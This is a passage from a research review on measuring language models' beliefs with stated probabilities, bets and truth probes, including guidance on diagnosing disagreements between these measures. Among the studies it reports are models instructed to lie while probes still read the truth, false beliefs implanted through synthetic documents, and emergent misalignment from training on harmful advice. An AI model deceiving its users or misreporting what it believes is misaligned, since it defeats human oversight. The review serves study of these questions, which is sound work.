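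Slocum and colleagues point out that a difference a probe can detect isn't necessarily disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected that difference. The standard probes may have the opposite fault of overstating belief. A persuasive prompt establishes what is true within the conversation, and a probe could track that even if what the model takes to be true hasn't lastingly changed.

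### Playing a role

A prompt can also ask the model to play someone who believes false things. In the role-play study by Sturgeon and colleagues, prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters lowered the probe's scores for false statements. But for all 15 personas, the scores fell less for falsehoods the character would have believed than for ones the character would have rejected, so the character's beliefs had a slight effect on the probe's scores.

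Other ways of producing false claims had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three kinds of training on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also made the model assert each falsehood, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often it maintained the claim. A separate test measured how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

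| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 examples of replies in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's worldview | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice that leads to broader misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row involves emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it endorse harmful views on unrelated subjects. Its probe figure comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other rows use the characters' outdated beliefs, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, playing a role after light training looks different from the other two. The lightly trained model spoke fluently as its character but usually backed down when challenged.

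The probe and the behaviour also agreed to some extent about individual statements. Within each persona, the probe's scores correlated at 0.21 with whether the lightly trained model defended the claim. All of these statements were false, so the correlation can't come from both measures tracking the truth. It remained when Sturgeon and colleagues used how much training had changed each score instead of the score itself. This suggests that it isn't only due to plausibility, which could make a falsehood both score higher and be easier to defend. The correlation is small, but the model had only one attempt at defending each claim, which makes the behavioural measure noisy.

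Prompts that argued for a fact reversed truth probes' classifications, but prompts that assigned a persona barely changed them. This is roughly what we should expect if the probes measure belief. The choice of statements may explain part of the difference, though. A model has strong grounds to reject claims about the luminiferous aether, and Slocum and colleagues' prompts also worked worst on their most absurd facts.

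### Telling the model to lie

Telling a model to lie seems like the simplest way to separate what it says from what it believes, but researchers have to check that the model obeys. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told several models to judge statements incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 97% to 10%, while Mistral 7B's fell only from 96% to 92%. If a probe's output for Mistral stayed the same, that would mean little, because Mistral's answers hardly changed either.

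Long and colleagues found that linear probes could predict the answers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. They take this as a sign that the models preserved the facts and reversed the answer late in processing. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction, and they trained the deceptive one to predict the false answer. That probe would succeed either by detecting the truth and reversing it or by detecting the answer the model was about to give. They also found that deceptive instructions changed the activations substantially, mostly in the early and middle layers. This doesn't show a change in belief, since a model has to represent an instruction to follow it.

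Retraining the probe for each instruction can make a stable representation seem to change. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B how to treat a rival. Probes retrained for each version on honest conversations had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 for the truth in conversations with rivals, while a single fixed probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986 on the same conversations, although both had perfect scores on honest ones.

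When only the prompt changes, the researcher should train the probe beforehand and keep it fixed. When training has changed the model's weights, a fixed probe may no longer fit, so it is better to report results from both the original probe and a retrained one. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for emergent misalignment, and the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the retrained one.

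In Jayabahu's game, a probe could still read the true digit even in a model that always lied to rivals, which fits the prediction that lying changes only what a model says. But the prompt had stated the digit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of that text instead of a judgment about what was true. Telling the model to lie about Oslo's latitude would be a better test, because the model would have to supply the fact itself.

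### Predicted and observed movements

The predictions in this table assume that the measures reflect one belief, or one confidence where the study concerns the model's own answers.

| Manipulation | Predicted movement | Observed movement |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a news article or adding a false one (Sarfati and colleagues) | Stated probability and probe move together | They usually moved in the same direction |
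| Steering Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence (Kumaran and colleagues) | Both measures of confidence rise and abstention falls | Abstention fell from 66.5% to 7.0% between the two extremes, and answer probabilities rose |
| Raising the threshold for answering (Kumaran and colleagues) | Abstention rises and confidence stays the same | Abstention rose, but the confidence scores came from before the change |
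| Asking Qwen2.5 7B again (Tran) | Little or no movement | Stated confidence fell, likelihood and the probe rose, and P(True) barely moved |
| Supplying a right instead of a wrong alternative (Tran) | All four signals differ in the same direction | They did, though stated confidence differed by only 0.02 |
| Arguing for a false fact in the prompt (Slocum and colleagues) | Behaviour and probe move together | Both moved, but the behaviour often reversed under challenge |
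| Training on documents that assume a false fact (Slocum and colleagues) | Behaviour and probe move together and stay moved | They did for most plausible facts, and less reliably for absurd ones |
| Assigning a persona by prompt or light training (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Speech moves and the probe does not | Speech moved a lot and the probe slightly |
| Training deeply on a character's worldview (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Speech alone if the model is pretending, all measures if its belief changed | Behaviour moved a lot and the probe moderately |
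| Training on harmful advice (Sturgeon and colleagues) | Speech alone if the model is pretending, all measures if its belief changed | Behaviour and the probe both moved clearly |
| Telling the model to lie (Long and colleagues; Jayabahu) | Speech moves and the probe does not | Answers reversed in some models, and a fixed probe still read the truth well in Jayabahu's game |

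## Deciding what a disagreement shows

When a model states a high probability for a claim but refuses to bet on it, researchers should rule out faults in the study before concluding that the model has no real belief about the claim. Almost any fault can produce this result. Noisy bets, mismatched prompts and badly trained probes all make measures disagree, even when the model has a single underlying belief.

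It helps to find out first where the disagreements occur. In one run of their analysis, Ghosh and colleagues found 90 questions on which a model stated low confidence but answered consistently, and all 90 came from two combinations of model and question set. When they pooled the combinations, the type of disagreement seemed to depend on features of the question, such as whether it contained digits. None of these features had a reliable effect within any single combination, so they had probably only indicated which set a question came from.

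### The order of diagnosis

The table first lists the explanations that are easiest to test and that would invalidate the later tests if true. For example, if a model's bets disagree with one another, a probe's disagreement with those bets is not a good reason to retrain the probe.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable measure | Repeat each measure in equivalent versions | The measure disagrees with itself about as much as with the other measure, and averaging more versions closes the gap |
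| Different targets | Write down exactly what each number is about, then convert it or ask again | The measures agree once both are about the same statement |
| Different contexts | Collect both measures after identical text, with and without reasoning | The gap closes when the text matches and returns when it doesn't |
| Preferences, politeness or role-play | Keep the evidence fixed and change the payoffs, the user's opinion or the assigned role | One measure shifts although the evidence is the same, and allowing for the shift closes the gap |
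| Failed probe | Test the probe on negations, new subjects and easy facts | It fails there, and a probe with better training data agrees with the other measures |
| No single belief | Correct every fault found so far, then change the evidence | Reliable measures still disagree on new statements, and evidence that moves one leaves the others where they were |

Several explanations can be true at once. After confirming one, the researcher should correct for it and see how much disagreement is left.

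Checking reliability includes checking that the prompt works. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B the instruction about confidence thresholds that they had used for GPT-4o, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically clear effect. This could be mistaken for evidence that Gemma ignored its own confidence, but 13 of the 20 paraphrases they then tried made it abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate at that threshold. It is reasonable to choose a prompt because the model follows it, as long as the choice doesn't depend on whether it makes two measures agree, which would rig the study.

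A change of prompt can also make models look much more consistent under one measure of confidence while barely changing the result under another. Pal and colleagues scored how consistently three open models stood by their more confident answers when a user objected. Telling the models to end their first answer with a confidence percentage raised this score by 0.192 when confidence was measured from repeated answers, but by only 0.009 when it was measured from token probabilities. A researcher who used only repeated answers might have thought that the prompt had largely fixed the inconsistency.

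Preferences must be estimated separately for each model. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how many points of increase in the threshold one extra point of confidence could offset. A model that treated its confidence and the threshold as on the same scale would have a value of 1. The value was 1.80 for GPT-4o, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma, so a correction that worked for one model would have been wrong for another.

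Politeness and role-play mostly affect a model's stated answers. For instance, training may have taught the model to avoid contradicting users. The researcher can test for this by assigning the user's opinion at random, as described earlier. If the model's stated probability for a claim rises when the user believes the claim, but its bets, which pay out according to the facts, stay the same, politeness is a likely cause.

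To conclude that a probe has failed, a researcher needs evidence other than the disagreement itself. If they discard every probe that contradicts the model's answers, the remaining probes will agree with the answers whatever the model believes. A probe's failure on negated versions of easy facts is independent evidence, and the researcher can test for it before comparing the probe with other measures.

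The last row of the table also needs positive evidence beyond contradictory probabilities. Suppose half of a group of patients exercise, and a model gives a 20% risk of diabetes to those who do and 30% to those who don't. It should then give 25% to a patient from the group when it isn't told whether the patient exercises. Yamin and colleagues tested this rule and found that models typically broke it by much more than a statistical model trained on the real outcomes did. Models that did well on the study's tests of whether decisions fit stated probabilities didn't necessarily do well on this one. A model can therefore act on probabilities that contradict each other, as people often do.

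### A worked disagreement

In an invented example, a model is tested on the statement "Rome lies further north than New York", which is true but surprising. The model states an 80% probability that it is true. It refuses a bet that wins 2 points if the statement is true and loses 1 if it is false, for which the betting threshold is 33.3%. A probe labels the statement "true". The model answers "yes" to five of ten wordings of the question.

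Taken at face value, these results contradict each other. If the model's degree of belief were 80%, the bet would gain 1.4 points on average. Caution could then explain the refusal only if the model counted a lost point more than eight times as heavily as a gained one. The split answers suggest a degree of belief near 50%. The probe's label fits both 50% and 80%, so it can't resolve the contradiction.

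The researcher starts at the top of the table. When the questions are reworded, the stated probability stays between 74% and 86% and the model refuses the bet nine times out of ten, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. All four measures are about the same statement, but their contexts differ, because the model reasoned in writing before it stated a probability and answered the other questions immediately.

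The first follow-up check is to ask every question with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the model states 55%, which fits the split answers. With reasoning, it recalls the two latitudes, states 80%, and answers "yes" in nine of the ten wordings. The split answers no longer contradict the stated 80%, because they reflect what the model takes to be true before reasoning. However, the model still refuses the bet after reasoning, so the conflict between its stated probability and its choice now looks worse, since both follow the same kind of reasoning. A study that stopped here would report that the model doesn't act on the probability it states.

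The second check offers the model a bet on the bag of 100 balls described earlier, with the same payoffs. The model accepts only when at least 85 balls are red, so it counts a lost point about 11 times as heavily as a gained one (2 × 85/15 = 11.3). It should therefore refuse the bet on Rome if its degree of belief is 80%, so the refusal is consistent with the stated probability.

Enough caution could explain any refusal, so the researcher should also test a prediction that could fail. With the same level of caution, a prize of 4 points lowers the threshold for accepting to 11.3/15.3, or about 74%. If the model's degree of belief is 80%, it should accept. If it does, the results fit a degree of belief of about 55% before reasoning and 80% after it, combined with strong loss aversion.

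If the model had instead accepted the second check's bet, on the bag with 40 red balls, its refusal to bet on Rome would imply a degree of belief below 40%. Caution couldn't explain the gap between that and 80%, so the researcher would have to continue down the table. In either case, one statement isn't enough, and the estimate of caution from the bag should also predict the model's bets on the other statements on the list.

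### One coherent belief or separate signals?

The same questions apply when whole studies disagree. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, because one hidden number predicts most of their answers. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that different signals of confidence aren't interchangeable, and Kumaran and colleagues' results fall between these two positions.

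| | Ghosh and colleagues | Kumaran and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5, up to 7 billion parameters | GPT-4o and three open models, from 27 to 671 billion parameters | Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra |
| What the numbers describe | Confidence in the model's own answer | Confidence in the model's own answer | Probability of an event |
| Reasoning | The probe read activations before the model wrote anything | Mostly immediate answers | Written reasoning before every answer |
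| Agreement | 0.086 between stated confidence and the probe | 0.32 to 0.43 between stated and probability-based confidence | Concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 in capable models |

Using a probe can't be the whole explanation. Ghosh and colleagues' three written measures of confidence hardly agreed with one another either, even though they resemble some of Smolin and Wilder's measures.

Smolin and Wilder fitted curves to their scores, while the correlation of 0.086 comes from raw scores, but this difference probably explains little of the gap between the two results. Fitting removes constant shifts, which a rank correlation like this one ignores anyway. The two statistics are also on different scales. If the scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.086 is equivalent to a concordance of about 0.53 or 0.54, where chance would give 0.5, so converting the numbers leaves nearly all of the gap.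 Combining many answers does reduce noise, but in Smolin and Wilder's best models a single stated probability did almost as well.

**Model capability** is the best-supported explanation for written answers. Smolin and Wilder gave all nine models the same prompts and analysed them in the same way, and agreement still rose with capability. Their weaker models resemble Ghosh and colleagues' models more than their stronger ones do. The difference in agreement between weaker and stronger models may be larger than they report, because they dropped every case in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and none for GPT-5.6 Terra, and the dropped cases were probably less coherent than the rest. However, capability covers several things, including size, training and how well a model reasons.

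**Reasoning.** Yamin and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of reasoning separately, because they ran GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. They estimated how much its decisions revealed about the outcome beyond what its stated probabilities did, where 0 means nothing. More reasoning lowered this figure from 0.145 to 0.075 for heart disease, where the confidence intervals didn't overlap. The figure also fell for fever and for colic in infants, but it rose from 0.019 to 0.046 for diabetes. Reasoning therefore helped somewhat in an already strong model. It may matter more in weaker models, since it greatly reduced contradictory decisions in some of the small Gemma and Qwen models described earlier.

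**Events or answers.** No data separate this explanation from the others, because none of these studies asked the same model for both the probability of an event and its confidence in its own answer. The difference could easily matter. A patient's age and blood pressure are in the prompt and vary from case to case, so the probability of kidney disease should vary too. When a model rates its own answer, it has no such list of evidence to use, and small models tend to give nearly the same high figure every time. Kumaran and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since even GPT-4o's two measures of confidence in its answers agreed only modestly. They also fit the explanation based on reasoning, because GPT-4o answered immediately.

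The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models were also much less coherent, so both conclusions could be correct for the models tested. But neither study shows whether the single number underlying a capable model's written answers would also match a probe's output.

An experiment could separate most of these explanations by testing one weak and one strong open-weight model, with and without reasoning, on questions about events and about the model's own answers. The researcher would collect the same four measures in each of the eight conditions. If agreement depended mainly on reasoning, for example, it should be high in all four conditions with reasoning, whichever model gave the answers.

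### How well people's beliefs and actions agree

Perfect agreement would be an unfair standard, because people don't reach it either. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-player games with three actions per player, and also stated what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given their stated beliefs, in almost half of the games. Random mistakes didn't fully account for this.

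Other experiments found better agreement. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), in *Experimental methods*, review several of them:

- Danz and colleagues found best responses between 60% and 80% of the time.
- Rey-Biel found 69.4% in games where one player's gain was the other's loss, and 64.9% in other games.
- Hyndman and colleagues found 62%, with the best agreement when people stated more extreme beliefs.

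These percentages need a correction for guessing before they can be compared with a model's, because someone choosing at random among three actions picks the best response a third of the time. If people follow their stated beliefs in a share *s* of games and otherwise choose at random, the best-response rate is *s* + (1 − *s*)/3. A rate of 69.4% then gives an *s* of 0.54, and a rate just over 50% gives about 0.25. Pal and colleagues' betting test had only two sides, so random bets would match half the time. The highest match rate, 79%, gives an *s* of 0.58, close to the better human results. But several of their models matched less often than random bets would.

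This comparison is rough because the people were predicting another player's choice, while the models were predicting world events and could see a market price. A best response is also easy to miss when two actions have nearly the same expected payoff, and the studies may differ in how often that happened. None of the human figures is equivalent to a correlation between a probe and a stated probability.

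The human results are more useful for showing how economists have interpreted disagreement. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people seemed to perceive a game differently when choosing an action and when stating a belief, and that the stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking. In the order of diagnosis, this would count as a difference in context. They did not conclude that their participants lacked beliefs. Wolff (2018), in *If I Don’t Trust Your Preferences, I Won’t Follow Mine*, lists inaccurate reports and unstable preferences as other possible causes. He adds that how well people's beliefs predict their choices depends heavily on whether they think other people's preferences are stable. A person may also hold a belief without using it. Charness and colleagues give the example of a gambler who knows that a die is biased but bets as if it were fair because the sums are easier.

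The way researchers ask for a belief also matters. *Belief elicitation* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) compared simply asking people with five methods that paid them according to their answers. The paid methods predicted people's own behaviour better, but simply asking did equally well on accuracy and on whether the probabilities added up correctly. The five paid methods didn't differ from one another, according to another summary of the paper. Charness and colleagues similarly found that simply asking seemed to do as well as complicated payment schemes, which participants often struggle to understand.

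This is another reason not to choose a measure of a language model's beliefs by its accuracy if the aim is to predict behaviour. The advantage of payment may not carry over to language models, since points may not work as an incentive for them.

Psychologists had a similar dispute about attitudes. Explicit measures are based on what people say they think of a group or a product, while implicit measures are based on how fast people sort words and pictures. The two often agree only weakly. Some psychologists took this to mean that people have two separate attitudes. Others thought that people have one attitude but adjust what they say about it, especially on sensitive subjects. A third group attributed the weak agreement to noise in reaction times. A low correlation fits all three views. Suppose the correlation is 0.25, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for the implicit measure and 0.8 for the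 explicit one. Correcting for noise raises the correlation to 0.25/√(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.40. This suggests that the measures have something in common, but people could still have two attitudes.

People often act against the beliefs they state, but they still have beliefs. If a model's statements and actions disagree about as often as people's do, that can't show that the model has no beliefs. It also doesn't show that the model has them, since separately learned responses could disagree at the same rate.

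### Wording the conclusion

A study's conclusion should name the model, the kind of statement and the context, because the results may not extend beyond them. It should also apply the thresholds the researcher set in advance. The following wording would suit a study with all four measures.

| Result | What the study may write | What it should not write |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement: every pair passes the criteria for convergent and discriminant validity, and all the measures respond to new evidence | "On these statements, the four measures behave as measures of one degree of belief." | "The model believes things in the way that people do." |
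| Partial agreement: some pairs pass | "Stated probabilities and bets appear to reflect one degree of belief. The probe does not measure it." | "The model secretly believes what the probe detects." |
| Failed agreement: no pair passes, although each measure is reliable and the checks found no other cause | "These measures do not reflect a single degree of belief in this model." | "Language models have no beliefs." |

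When only some of the measures agree, what researchers can conclude depends on which ones. If the probe and the bets agree but the stated probability differs from both, they can conclude that the model's reports leave out something that guides its choices. Calling the reports dishonest requires separate evidence that the model misreports on purpose.

A study with unreliable measures doesn't belong in any row. If two versions of the same bet correlate at 0.2, the researcher hasn't tested whether bets agree with other measures, so it is accurate to call the test inconclusive.
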